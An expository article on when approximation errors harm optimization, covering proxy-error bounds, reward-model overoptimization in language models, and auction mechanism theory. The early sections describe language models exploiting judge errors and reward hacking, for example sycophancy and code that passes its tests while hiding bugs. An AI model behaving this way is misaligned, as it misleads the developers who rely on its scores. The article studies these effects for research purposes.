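# Which approximation errors a strong optimizer can exploit and which are provably harmless

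## What an approximation error is and what it means to exploit one

An approximation error is the difference between a true quantity or optimum and its stand-in. People often accept such errors because the true quantity takes too much computation to find or can't be observed before a decision is due. Most of these errors do little damage. They can cause harm when a strong optimizer searches for whatever scores best on the stand-in, since the highest scores tend to occur where the stand-in overestimates the true value. Economists met this problem in auctions, statisticians in tests that people query repeatedly, and computer scientists in online learning and robust optimization. Developers of AI systems now meet it whenever they train a language model against an automatic judge. Some errors let the optimizer gain without limit, while for others a theorem caps the loss.

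Choosing a seating chart is a small example of the problem. In *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, Chen and You (2026) consider a teacher who wants to pair deskmates in the way that raises average achievement most. Sitting together affects which pupils become friends, and those friendships affect how well they do. A class of 24 can be paired in about 316 billion ways, so no school can try them all. The teacher instead fits a model to past seating charts and picks the chart with the highest predicted achievement.

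Predicted achievement is a proxy, an approximate objective optimized in place of the true one. The optimizer is the program that searches for the seating chart with the best score. Regret is the true value lost relative to a stated benchmark, here the achievement that the best chart would have produced. To exploit an error is to gain, either on the proxy or for oneself, because of the error and at the expense of the true objective. Suppose the model overstates how often a strong and a weak pupil become friends at a shared desk, because few such pairs sat together in the past. The program will then seat strong pupils beside weak ones throughout the room. Nobody intended this, but predicted achievement goes up and actual achievement may not.

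In AI the true objective is often an expert's judgment. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the example of a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, which costs too much to obtain for every draft a language model produces in training. Developers therefore use a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs in place of human judgment, or have another language model act as the judge. The policy is the rule by which the system in training chooses its outputs, and the base policy is that rule before any optimization. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including those whose scores are too high. A public example is the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI says it believes that the update's changes together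 weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattering, agreeable answers) in check.

Proxies differ from goals for ordinary reasons. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) gives the examples of a standardized test, which has room for only so many items, and a journal, which must accept or reject a study before anyone knows whether it will replicate. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives mathematics as an exception, where the error is zero because a sound proof checker accepts a proof of a precisely stated theorem exactly when the proof is valid. Almost everywhere else the error is positive, and the kind of error matters.

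### A proxy that is close everywhere

Write V(x) for the true value of option x and P(x) for its proxy score. Suppose the two differ by at most ε on every option the optimizer could choose. This largest difference is the uniform error. Let b be the option with the highest true value and c the option with the highest score. Then:

1. V(c) ≥ P(c) − ε, because the proxy is within ε of the truth at c.
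2. P(c) ≥ P(b), because c has the highest score.
3. P(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the proxy is within ε of the truth at b.

Together the lines give V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2ε, so choosing by the proxy loses at most 2ε. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. For example, suppose two options are truly worth 0.52 and 0.50, with ε = 0.01. If the proxy underrates the better one by 0.01 and overrates the other by 0.01, both score 0.51, and a tie-break can select the worse option and lose the full 0.02.

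The proof does not depend on the strength of the optimizer. A faster computer or a better search only gets closer to c, and the 2ε bound already covers c. Chen and You prove that if the search stops short of the highest score by some amount, that amount is added to the 2ε. Their result therefore covers both parts of the definition of approximation error, an approximate objective and an approximate optimum, as long as the options and their true values do not change during the search.

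### A proxy that is close only on average

Developers rarely know the uniform error. They usually measure the average error over outcomes drawn from a fixed distribution, which gives no comparable guarantee. Suppose the best of 1,000 options has a true value of 0.9, and a proxy scores every option correctly except one, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. The average error across the options is 0.001, but the optimizer picks the worthless option and loses 0.9. If a proxy is instead off by 0.01 on every option, its average error is ten times larger, but the optimizer loses at most 0.02.

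A spot check of 100 of the 1,000 options, chosen at random, misses the bad one nine times in ten. Multiplying the average error over N equally weighted options by N always gives a uniform bound, but here that bound is 1, which rules out nothing, and the method is hopeless for 316 billion seating charts.

Dandapanthula and colleagues construct an example of the same problem for a language model. In their example, a good answer has true reward 0 and every bad answer has true reward −1, but the judge scores bad answers slightly above 0. If the base policy produces a bad answer once in a thousand times and the judge scores it 0.1, the judge's average error over the base policy's answers is 0.0011. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by the exponential of β times its score and rescales, where β measures optimization pressure. At β = 69 about half of the policy's answers are bad,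 and at β = 100 about 96 percent are. A bound for this setting must also account for coverage, which here means roughly how much probability the base policy gives to the outputs that training may end up favoring, including bad ones.

How contrived is the single overrated option? Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, argue that real tasks look much like it. Most ways of acting are bad, and data are too scarce to pin down the value of more than a few, so a proxy fitted to those data will overrate some of the bad ones and a maximizer will land there, an effect with the name of the optimizer's curse. They also prove a sharper version of the 2ε bound. In the notation above,

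V(b) − V(c) ≤ min over x of { [V(b) − V(x)] + [V(x) − P(x)] } + max over x of { P(x) − V(x) }.

The minimum is small if at least one reasonably good option is not seriously underrated, whereas the maximum is small only if no option scores far above its worth. Setting x = b in the minimum recovers the 2ε bound. In the example with 1,000 options, the worthless option gives the minimum, 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The maximum is 1, so the bound is 0.9, which equals the loss.

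Overrating and underrating have very different effects. If the proxy had given a mediocre option a score of 0 and left the rest alone, there would have been no loss. If it had given the best option a score of 0, the loss would have been the gap to the runner-up, perhaps a hundredth. An error can even be large on every option and cause no loss. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding the same constant to every true reward leaves the ranking unchanged. The 2ε bound is therefore a sufficient condition for safety but far from a necessary one.

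Underrating an output can help an optimizer that learns step by step. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient raises the probability of an output faster the more probable it already is. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre output starts out much more probable than the best, training on the true reward makes the mediocre output even more probable, and progress toward the best one stalls. If the mediocre output is falsely scored −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. They prove that the delay avoided this way can be arbitrarily long.

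### Three kinds of optimizer

The 2ε bound assumes an optimizer that only selects the highest-scoring option and does not change the errors. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Wahi separates what such a method could reach from what it finds in a given number of draws. If each draw hits one of the 1,000 options at random, 16 draws find the overrated one 1.6 percent of the time, and 5,000 draws find it more than 99 percent of the time. The proxy may therefore show no sign of failing under weak optimization. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this pattern extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure for control.

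An optimizer with private information can create approximation errors. Suppose the teacher asks pupils whom they work well with and feeds the answers into the model. A pupil who wants to sit beside a friend can distort the answer, so the size of the error is partly that pupil's choice, and no ε fixed in advance describes it. If anything protects the teacher, it is a truthful mechanism, a set of rules under which no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences. The same is true of an auction and its bidders. In both cases the test is whether a participant can gain by lying, which may be possible even when the seating chart or allocation is within one percent of the optimum.

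Some optimizers adapt to the system's past answers. Suppose a pupil can retake the same 20-question multiple-choice quiz, with four options per question, and sees only the total mark each time. By changing one answer at a time, the pupil can work out the whole key within 41 sittings and get full marks on the next without learning anything about the subject. The mark was a decent proxy at the first sitting, but it failed because each result revealed a little about how the quiz awards marks. How quickly this happens depends on the optimizer's access to the evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a scale of access that runs from a general idea of the evaluation method, to the ability to query the evaluator, to its full weights and source code. The essay treats incentive separately. Training a policy directly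 on an evaluator's score gives the policy every incentive to fool the evaluator, while using a tool only to inspect the finished system creates much less incentive to fool the tool.

A capable AI policy may be all three at once. Training repeatedly selects for high scores in response to the judge's earlier verdicts, and the policy may have information about its own work that the judge lacks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe code that runs fast and passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an untested input. They argue that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps of this kind, even without deliberate deception. Developers also patch their judges when they notice an exploit. Wahi treats this case separately from adaptation to a fixed judge because each patch changes the problem the policy is solving.

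### What "harmless" means

"Harmless" always means a bound under stated conditions. Four questions bring the conditions out:

1. How does the result measure the error?
2. What may the optimizer do?
3. What loss does it bound?
4. How large is the constant?

The 2ε bound applies to an optimizer that can only select from the available options. If ε is the largest error over all those options, the optimizer's regret against the best of them is at most 2ε.

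The correlation between a proxy and the true goal can be misleading. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the goal and the error both follow bell curves, with the goal varying more, and keep only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining options falls to zero, but their average true value keeps rising without limit. If the goal has twice the variance of the error and the two are independent, that average is about two-thirds of the threshold. They call this outcome benign and use "strong" only when optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

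The same error can be harmful under one optimizer and harmless under another. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that wrong scores on rare outputs ruin a policy as optimization pressure grows without limit. Shang and colleagues classify such errors as benign, but their result is for policy gradient over a fixed training time, which is too short for the rare outputs to gain much probability.

Definitions of the loss vary just as much. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the true one. They prove that, over the set of all randomized policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. A proxy with uniform error 0.01 will normally fail this test, even though optimizing it loses at most 0.02 in true value. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking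 relative to a base policy. It occurs when optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy leads to lower true reward than that policy had. By this standard, raising true reward from 0.5 to 0.6 is not reward hacking, though the regret is 0.3 if 0.9 was available. FAR.AI's essay sets a more lenient standard, under which the robustness problem would count as solved even if attackers could permanently trick an AI system into giving them 10 percent more resources in a trade, provided that no catastrophe could follow.

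Many guarantees are weak because of their constants. Shang and colleagues' result on rare outputs compares a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true rewards, in a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients. The two policies stay within a distance δ of each other up to training time T if the wrongly scored outputs start with a total probability of at most 2δ / (Δ · exp(10B²T)), where Δ is the largest scoring error and B is the length of the longest feature vector by which the policy represents an output. If Δ and B are 1 and δ is 0.01, this limit is about 9 in 10 million at T = 1 and about 4 in 100 billion at T = 2. Actual training may tolerate a much higher starting probability than this worst-case formula allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

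## Proofs from auctions that approximate solutions reward lying

The 2ε bound does not cover auctions, where the scores are values that bidders declare and can misstate. Economists have solved the problem of misstated values for auctioneers who want each item to go where it is worth most and who can compute the best allocation exactly. When the allocation is only approximate, their solution can almost always reward lying.

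William Vickrey described the simplest version in 1961. Each bidder submits a sealed bid for a single item, the highest bidder wins, and the price is the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid therefore determines whether they win but not what they pay if they do. Suppose the item is worth $100 to a bidder and the best rival bid is $80. Any bid above $80 wins at a price of $80, and any bid below $80 gives up a profit of $20. If the best rival bid is $120, winning means overpaying by $20. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning no other bid does better, whatever the rivals do.

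### The payment formula

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to any choice among outcomes, such as who gets which of many items. Each participant i has a private valuation vᵢ and submits a declared valuation wᵢ, which may be a lie. The mechanism picks the outcome o with the highest total declared value and pays each participant

pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(o) + hᵢ(w₋ᵢ).

The sum covers everyone except i, and hᵢ can be any function of the others' declarations, written w₋ᵢ. A negative payment means that the participant pays. Participant i's utility is the true value of the outcome plus the payment:

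uᵢ = [ vᵢ(o) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(o) ] + hᵢ(w₋ᵢ).

The bracketed expression is total welfare, with participant i counted at its true value and the others at their declared values. Participant i's declaration cannot change the last term. Participant i therefore does best when the mechanism maximizes the bracketed expression, which it does when i declares honestly.

The usual choice of hᵢ is minus the highest welfare the others could have had without i. Each participant then pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others. For a single item this is Vickrey's rule, since the runner-up would have won the item if the winner had not taken part.

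The argument requires the exact maximum, which is often infeasible to compute. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, such as radio licenses for neighboring regions. Ten bidders can divide 30 items in 10³⁰ ways, and finding the best division is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. The obvious shortcut is to run a fast approximation algorithm and compute the VCG payments from its output. Nisan and Ronen (2011) call the result a VCG-based mechanism in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*.

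### Small errors that reward a lie

Nisan and Ronen use a flawed Vickrey auction to illustrate the problem. The auction gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. The item is worth $2 million to Alice, $1.7 million to Bob and $1 million to Carol. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. But if Alice lowers her bid to $1.5 million, she becomes the second-highest bidder and pays $1 million for an item she values at $2 million. Bob can respond by bidding $1.2 million, and Alice can undercut him again. If Bob guesses badly and bids $0.9 million while Alice is still at $1.5 million, Carol wins.

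Alice no longer has a dominant strategy. If she makes any positive bid and both rivals bid less, she is the highest bidder and loses, although a bid between theirs would have won the item at the price of the lower one. A bid of zero never wins against positive bids. Her best bid always varies with her rivals' bids, so the outcome depends on what bidders guess about each other.

Much smaller errors have the same effect. In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham give an example with two items, a and b. Red bids 10 for a, Green bids 19 for the pair and Blue bids 8 for b. A greedy algorithm ranks the bids by average price per item and accepts each one that doesn't conflict with a bid it has already accepted. It accepts Red and Blue, for a total of 18, although accepting Green would have given 19. Without Red, Green would have won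 both items, so the others would have received a value of 19 instead of 8. The VCG formula charges Red the difference, 11, for an item Red values at 10. If Red bids 9 instead, its bid ranks below Green's average of 9.5, so Red loses and pays nothing.

Greater precision does not remove the incentive to lie. Suppose an algorithm rounds bids down to the nearest power of 1.1 and breaks ties in favor of the first bidder. An item is worth 1.05 to the first bidder and 1.09 to the second. If both bid truthfully, both bids round to 1 and the first bidder wins. The second bidder can instead declare 1.1, win, pay 1.05 and gain 0.04. Finer rounding makes the gain smaller, but there are always values close enough together for the same lie to be profitable.

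In all three examples the lie improves the allocation because, by the utility formula, a bidder under VCG payments can gain only by steering the algorithm to an outcome with higher welfare, given what the others have declared. The gain is at most the welfare that the algorithm missed. (The flawed Vickrey auction simplifies the payments. Under the full formula Alice would receive $0.7 million when Bob wins, and her lie would gain her $0.3 million, exactly the welfare lost by giving Bob the item.) Lying does damage when several bidders try to correct the algorithm at once without knowing one another's bids. In the flawed auction, honest bidding cost $0.3 million of welfare, but the round that Carol won cost $1 million.

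### Why almost no approximation escapes

Nisan and Ronen prove that, for combinatorial auctions, a better approximation algorithm essentially can't avoid the problem. Their very modest test for a "reasonable" mechanism is that whenever only one bidder wants an item, that bidder gets it. Any truthful VCG-based mechanism must either find the exact optimum or fail this test, so unless P = NP, every fast one fails it.

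Truthfulness directly implies only local optimality, meaning that no single bidder can improve total welfare by changing its own declaration. Most of the proof extends this to a global optimum. Let O be the set of allocations that the algorithm can produce. Suppose that at the true valuations v the algorithm does not choose y, the best allocation in O. Some other declarations w must produce y, because y is in O. Define a third set of declarations, z, which agree with v except that each bidder puts an enormous value on any bundle containing its share of y.

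1. Start from w, where the output is y, and switch the bidders from w to z one at a time. The output must stay at y. Each switched bidder can still secure its share of y by declaring its old valuation, so a truthful mechanism has to give it at least that share. If the algorithm moved to a different allocation that was better still, a bidder whose true valuation was the old one would have gained by declaring the new one.
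2. Switch the bidders from z to v one at a time. At every stage y is still the best allocation in O, and the bidder who has just switched could bring it back by declaring z. A truthful mechanism must therefore keep choosing y.
3. After the last switch the declarations are v and the output is y, which contradicts the assumption that the algorithm misses y at v.

A truthful VCG-based mechanism must therefore always pick the best allocation in O, apart from exact ties. If it falls short of the true optimum, some allocation must be missing from O. If each bidder wants only the bundle that the missing allocation would give it, then no two bidders want the same item, yet at least one bidder fails to get an item that only it wants.

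The result is worse when the mechanism buys services and tries to minimize their total cost, for example by choosing a route through a network whose links have different owners. Nisan and Ronen call an algorithm "degenerate" if, even with a fixed number of participants, its excess cost has no upper limit, either in absolute terms or relative to the optimum. They prove that a truthful VCG-based mechanism for such problems is either optimal or degenerate.

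Suppose there are two parallel links, A costing 10 and B costing 11, and the algorithm picks B, an error of 10 percent. Now let B's cost rise to 1,000. If the algorithm then switched to A, B's owner could have claimed a cost of 1,000 from the start. Total cost would have fallen from 11 to 10, and under VCG payments the owner's utility would have risen by 1. To remain truthful, the mechanism has to keep choosing B at 1,000 and at any higher cost. With more links, the proof raises the cost of every link outside the best route, one owner at a time.

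Both theorems extend to affine maximizers, which are VCG mechanisms that weight participants or outcomes differently. The theorems concern worst cases, and Nisan and Ronen allow that a degenerate algorithm may do well by some other measure. It also remains open in their paper whether similar theorems hold when valuations have an upper limit or the algorithm is randomized. The theorems do not cover payments outside the VCG family or weaker standards than truthfulness, such as the one used for Nisan and Ronen's "second-chance" mechanism.

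### Errors that no report can steer

The proof allows one exception, maximal-in-range algorithms, which fix a list of allowed outcomes before seeing any bids and always pick the best outcome on that list. With VCG payments, such an algorithm is truthful because it is an exact VCG mechanism for a smaller problem. A better outcome may exist off the list, but no declaration can make the algorithm choose it, and an honest declaration already gets the bidder the outcome on the list that maximizes its utility.

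The crudest example sells everything as one bundle to whoever values it most. Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, construct a much better one for m identical items and n bidders. It groups the items into n² equal bundles plus a remainder and finds the best way to hand out whole bundles. This always achieves at least half the optimal welfare. If the bidder with the most items in the true optimum accounts for at least half the welfare, giving that bidder everything is enough to reach half. Otherwise, the other bidders account for more than half. The first bidder has at least m/n items, which are enough to round every other bidder's share up to whole bundles.

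For the same problem, a fast algorithm can come within 1 percent of the optimum, or as close as anyone likes. Dobzinski and Nisan point out that combining it with VCG payments does not, in general, give a truthful mechanism. So an error of 1 percent can reward lying while an error of 50 percent does not, because the incentive to lie depends on whether a participant's report can steer the error, not on the error's size.

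The incentive to lie depends on the payments as well as the algorithm. Lehmann and colleagues keep their greedy algorithm but charge each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Red now pays 9.5 and Blue pays nothing. Green would have to bid more than 20 to win a pair worth 19. The allocation still falls short of the optimum by 1, but no bidder can gain by lying about its value. This works for single-minded bidders, who each want one particular bundle, provided that the algorithm is monotone, meaning that a winning bidder who offers more, or asks for only part of its bundle, must still win.

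Some natural algorithms fail that test. Chekuri and Gamzu (2009), in *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing*, study one that fills two containers in turn. It packs each container once by value and once by value per unit of size, then keeps the better packing. In one version of their example, a small item with a declared value of 0.5 is packed. If its owner declares 0.6, the item moves to the front of the value-per-size ranking and makes that packing of the first container worse. The algorithm then fills both containers with large items and leaves the small one out. An owner whose item is truly worth 0.6 does better by declaring 0.5, and no payment rule can make this algorithm truthful.

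### What a fixed range costs

Dobzinski and Nisan also prove that for m identical items and unrestricted valuations, no fast VCG-based mechanism can guarantee more than half the optimal welfare. Suppose there are two bidders and the range omits the split that gives s items to the first and m − s to the second. Let the first bidder have value 1 for s or more items and 0 for fewer, and let the second have value 1 for m − s or more and 0 for fewer. The missing split is worth 2, and every other split is worth at most 1. A mechanism that guarantees more than half the optimal welfare must therefore include every split in its range. It then always finds the exact optimum, which requires communication proportional to m and is infeasible when m is very large.

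Randomization can remove this limit. In *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Dobzinski and Dughmi (2009) give a mechanism that chooses from a fixed range of lotteries over allocations instead of a fixed range of allocations. It gets as close to the optimum as desired in reasonable time, and bidders who care only about their expected gain do best by bidding honestly. It uses randomness only to cancel the whole sale with some probability, as Dughmi, Fu and Kleinberg (2018) note in *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms*.

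Fixed ranges do far worse when the items differ. Submodular bidders, for example, gain less from an extra item the more they already have. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) shows that for these bidders, with m items and a feasible amount of communication, even the best fixed range can fall short of the optimum by a factor of about √m, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 items, that factor is roughly 100, while algorithms that can assume honest bids guarantee a factor below 1.6. With unrestricted valuations, the best factor for a fixed range is about m/log m, compared with √m for honest bids.

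Dughmi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for k submodular bidders no fast maximal-in-range mechanism can guarantee a fraction of the optimum noticeably above 1/k. Selling everything as one bundle already guarantees 1/k. Mossel, Papadimitriou and colleagues had earlier found the underlying reason in auctions with two bidders, in *VC v. VCG* (2009). A range that closely approximates the optimum must include every way of dividing some fairly large subset of the items, so optimizing over it means solving a smaller version of the original hard problem exactly.

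In some settings, other truthful mechanisms provably cannot avoid these drawbacks either. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (Dobzinski, 2009) constructs an admittedly artificial auction of identical items to two bidders. Given honest bids, a fast algorithm can get as close to the optimum as desired, but no fast deterministic truthful mechanism guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimum. Picking a bidder at random and giving that bidder its preferred quantity guarantees half the optimum on average.

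The strongest evidence for ordinary combinatorial auctions comes from *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026), which considers deterministic mechanisms in which honesty is best however the other bidders behave, even irrationally. If such a mechanism never pays bidders or leaves an honest one worse off, and uses a feasible amount of communication, it cannot improve on the m/log m factor for unrestricted valuations by more than a constant. Qiu and Weinberg's fixed range already achieves that factor. A weaker definition of truthfulness requires only that honesty be best when the other bidders also follow the rules. The best known deterministic mechanisms under that definition still use fixed ranges, but nobody has proved that such mechanisms must do worse than algorithms with honest bids when valuations are unrestricted.

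## Proofs that the cost of manipulation in a mechanism can be bounded

Mechanisms that make honesty the best strategy whatever the other participants do often lose much of the optimal welfare. A designer can instead require only that honesty be the best strategy on average, or let people lie and bound how much welfare this loses.

### A small gain for the liar, a large loss for others

Economists call a participant's private preferences its type. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if honesty maximizes every participant's expected utility when the others are honest and their types come from a known distribution. In an ε-BIC mechanism a lie can gain at most ε on average:

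E[uᵢ(tᵢ, r)] − E[uᵢ(tᵢ, tᵢ)] ≤ ε for every participant i, true type tᵢ and false report r.

Here uᵢ(tᵢ, r) is participant i's utility from reporting r when their true type is tᵢ, and the expectation is over the others' types. Mechanisms designed by computer are often only ε-BIC, because the designer rounded the types to a grid or trained a neural network on a sample of them.

Under payment rules other than VCG, a profitable lie can lower welfare even when everyone else is honest. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two items and two bidders, each of whom wants only one item. The first bidder knows which item is better, and values it at 1 + ε and the other at 1. The second bidder doesn't know, and values the better item at 2 and the other at 0. The first bidder reports which item is better,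 and the mechanism sells that item to the second bidder for 2 and the other to the first bidder for 1. If the first bidder lies, it gains ε, but the second pays 2 for an item it values at 0, and welfare falls from 3 to 1 + ε.

Theorems about the welfare and revenue of ε-BIC mechanisms usually assume honest reports, so they don't cover cases where bidders lie. Conitzer and colleagues point out that even a small gain can tempt bidders who face the same mechanism repeatedly and have time to find a profitable lie.

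### Converting ε-BIC mechanisms into truthful ones

One remedy is to remove the remaining incentive to lie. For a single buyer whose types are all equally likely, Conitzer and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from one type to another if the first would be at least as well off with the second's outcome and payment. The arrow's weight is the gain.
2. If some arrows form a loop in which at least one type strictly gains, give each type in the loop the outcome and payment its arrow points to. Revenue stays the same and no type is worse off, so welfare cannot fall.
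3. Once no such loop remains, pick a type that gains by lying and that no other type strictly envies. Lower its payment until the gain is gone, and give the same discount to any type that would otherwise begin to envy it. If a new loop appears, return to step 2.

When some types are more likely than others, step 2 swaps only a fraction of the outcomes. With several bidders, the procedure treats each one separately, using outcomes averaged over the other bidders' types. The resulting mechanism is exactly BIC, achieves at least as much welfare as the original, and loses at most ε in revenue for each possible type of each bidder.

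That loss is small only if there are few types. Suppose a buyer has 1,000 equally likely types. Type j pays j cents for product j, and would value product j − 1 just as highly. Each type above the first can then gain one cent by posing as the type below. To remove this incentive while every type keeps its product, product 2 can cost no more than product 1, and so on up to product 1,000. All prices therefore fall to one cent, and average revenue drops from about $5 to one cent. Conitzer and colleagues use an example like this to argue that no conversion that preserves welfare can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor.

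Auctions designed by neural networks often come with a weaker guarantee, in which the gain from lying is at most ε on average over the bidder's own types as well. Conitzer and colleagues prove that for unequal type probabilities, no conversion can always preserve welfare and nearly all revenue. The following example, similar to theirs, has three types of buyer:

| Share of buyers | Values | Buys | Price |
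|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | basic $1 | basic | $1 |
| 0.1% | basic $99, standard $100 | standard | $100 |
| 50% | standard $100, premium $101 | premium | $101 |

Only the rare type can gain by lying. It gains $98 by posing as the first type, or about 10 cents averaged across all buyers. To prevent this, the seller must cut the price of the standard product to $2, and then the price of the premium product to $3 so that premium buyers don't switch. Average revenue falls from about $51 to $2. If the seller may instead give the rare type the basic product, average welfare falls by a tenth of a cent and revenue by about 10 cents. The large loss therefore comes from requiring the seller to preserve the original welfare exactly.

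Other limits hold even for mechanisms that are ε-BIC in the full sense. In the example with two items, where one bidder's value depends on what the other knows, every BIC mechanism earns at most 2.5 + ε/2 instead of 3. Making honesty a dominant strategy can also reduce revenue. In an auction of two items to two bidders who value each item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, an ε-BIC mechanism can earn slightly more than 3.1875 however small ε is, but no dominant-strategy mechanism can earn more than 3.125.

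### Conversions that work from samples

Conitzer and colleagues' procedure needs the exact average outcome of every report. With ten bidders who have ten types each, computing one such average directly means going through a billion combinations of the others' types. Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction*, avoid this by sampling. They build on a technique called replica-surrogate matching, which works as follows for each bidder:

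1. Draw one group of types, the replicas, from the bidder's distribution and add the bidder's own report to it. Draw a second group of the same size, the surrogates.
2. Calculate how well each replica would do, on average, by reporting each surrogate's type to the original mechanism at slightly discounted prices.
3. Pair replicas with surrogates so that the total is as high as possible, and charge VCG payments for the pairing.
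4. Enter the surrogate paired with the bidder's report into the original mechanism in the bidder's place.

Step 3 makes any profitable misreport on the bidder's behalf, so the bidder gains nothing by lying. The surrogates follow the same distribution as honest bidders, so the other bidders' incentives don't change.

Step 2 of the argument needs exact numbers, and the argument can fail if sample averages are used instead. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues, 2017) shows why with two urns. Urn A always contains a prize worth 2 to the participant. Urn B contains a prize worth 1 or a prize worth 3, with the first slightly more likely, so urn A is better on average. A mechanism that samples both urns and assigns the one with the higher average will sometimes assign B by mistake. The participant can prevent this by claiming that the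 prize worth 3 is worthless. Taking more samples makes the mistake less likely but never rules it out, so the participant always gains a little by lying.

Their solution chooses each urn j with probability proportional to exp(λvⱼ), where vⱼ is its true expected value on a scale from 0 to 1. This rule exactly maximizes expected value plus a bonus for randomness, and the bonus doesn't depend on the report, so suitable payments make honesty optimal. With m urns and λ = (log m)/ε, the rule loses at most ε in expected value.

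The mechanism can make this choice without ever knowing vⱼ:

1. Pick an urn at random, and draw a number K from a Poisson distribution with mean λ.
2. Draw K prizes from the urn. For each, flip a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the prize's value.
3. If all K coins land heads, which happens with probability exp(λ(vⱼ − 1)), assign the urn. Otherwise start again.

Dughmi and colleagues add a step that keeps the number of samples manageable when λ is large. With this step, the participant gets urn B almost half the time if it is only slightly worse than A. Such errors are far more frequent than sampling mistakes, but they create no incentive to lie because the payments cancel any gain from a false report.

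Cai and colleagues adapt this method to protect revenue. If the mechanism can always leave a participant out, the method needs only samples from the type distributions, and it loses at most a constant times n√ε in revenue for n participants with values between 0 and 1. If the mechanism can't, as when a town decides whether to build a bridge, their second method needs full knowledge of the distributions and loses at most a constant times nmε, where m is the largest number of types any participant has. With ten participants, 100 types each and ε = 0.0001, both expressions equal 0.1 before multiplying by the constant.

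### Turning any algorithm into a truthful mechanism

A black-box reduction turns an algorithm into a truthful mechanism that performs nearly as well, by running the algorithm on chosen inputs without seeing its code. *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Hartline and Lucier, 2009) gave the first such reduction for welfare with known type distributions. It covers participants whose preferences can be described by a single number. Dughmi and colleagues' exact sampling method extends the result to richer preferences, with exact BIC and a welfare loss of at most ε. So if the distributions are known and there are few enough types, making a mechanism BIC need not reduce welfare by the large factors that fixed ranges do in combinatorial auctions.

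Without a known distribution, a designer would want a reduction that turns any algorithm into a mechanism where honesty is a dominant strategy, while preserving the algorithm's worst-case guarantee. Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier prove in *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* (2011) that no reduction can do this in general. Every reduction that makes honesty dominant worsens some algorithm's guarantee by a factor that grows as a power of the number of participants, n. Suksompong notes in *On Black-Box Transformations in Downward-Closed Environments* (2017) that their construction needs only two possible values per participant, the higher being n^0.7 times the lower, or about 126 times for 1,000 participants.

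Suksompong asks whether it helps if the mechanism can always leave participants out. Suppose an algorithm returns allocation C on one secret input and allocation D on every other. A truthful reduction that matches the algorithm's welfare everywhere must return C on the secret input, and anyone who loses there must still lose after bidding less. On the neighboring input where one loser bids less, D would make that participant a winner, so the reduction must still use C or part of it. Repeating this step forces the reduction to use C or part of it on inputs far from the secret one, where it cannot feasibly discover C. Suksompong proves that no truthful reduction can guarantee even a constant fraction of the algorithm's welfare on every input when there are two possible values and their ratio grows more slowly than n. This guarantee becomes possible when there are few possible values and each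 is at least about n times the next.

Knowing the distribution of buyers' types doesn't help if there are too many types. A buyer who values each of 30 goods at one of two levels has about a billion possible types, and the known reductions take time that grows with this number. Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos prove in *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019) that every fast reduction must lower the expected welfare of some algorithms by a factor of about n^(1/4), even with one buyer whose values for n goods are independent and add up. For 10,000 goods, this factor is 10.

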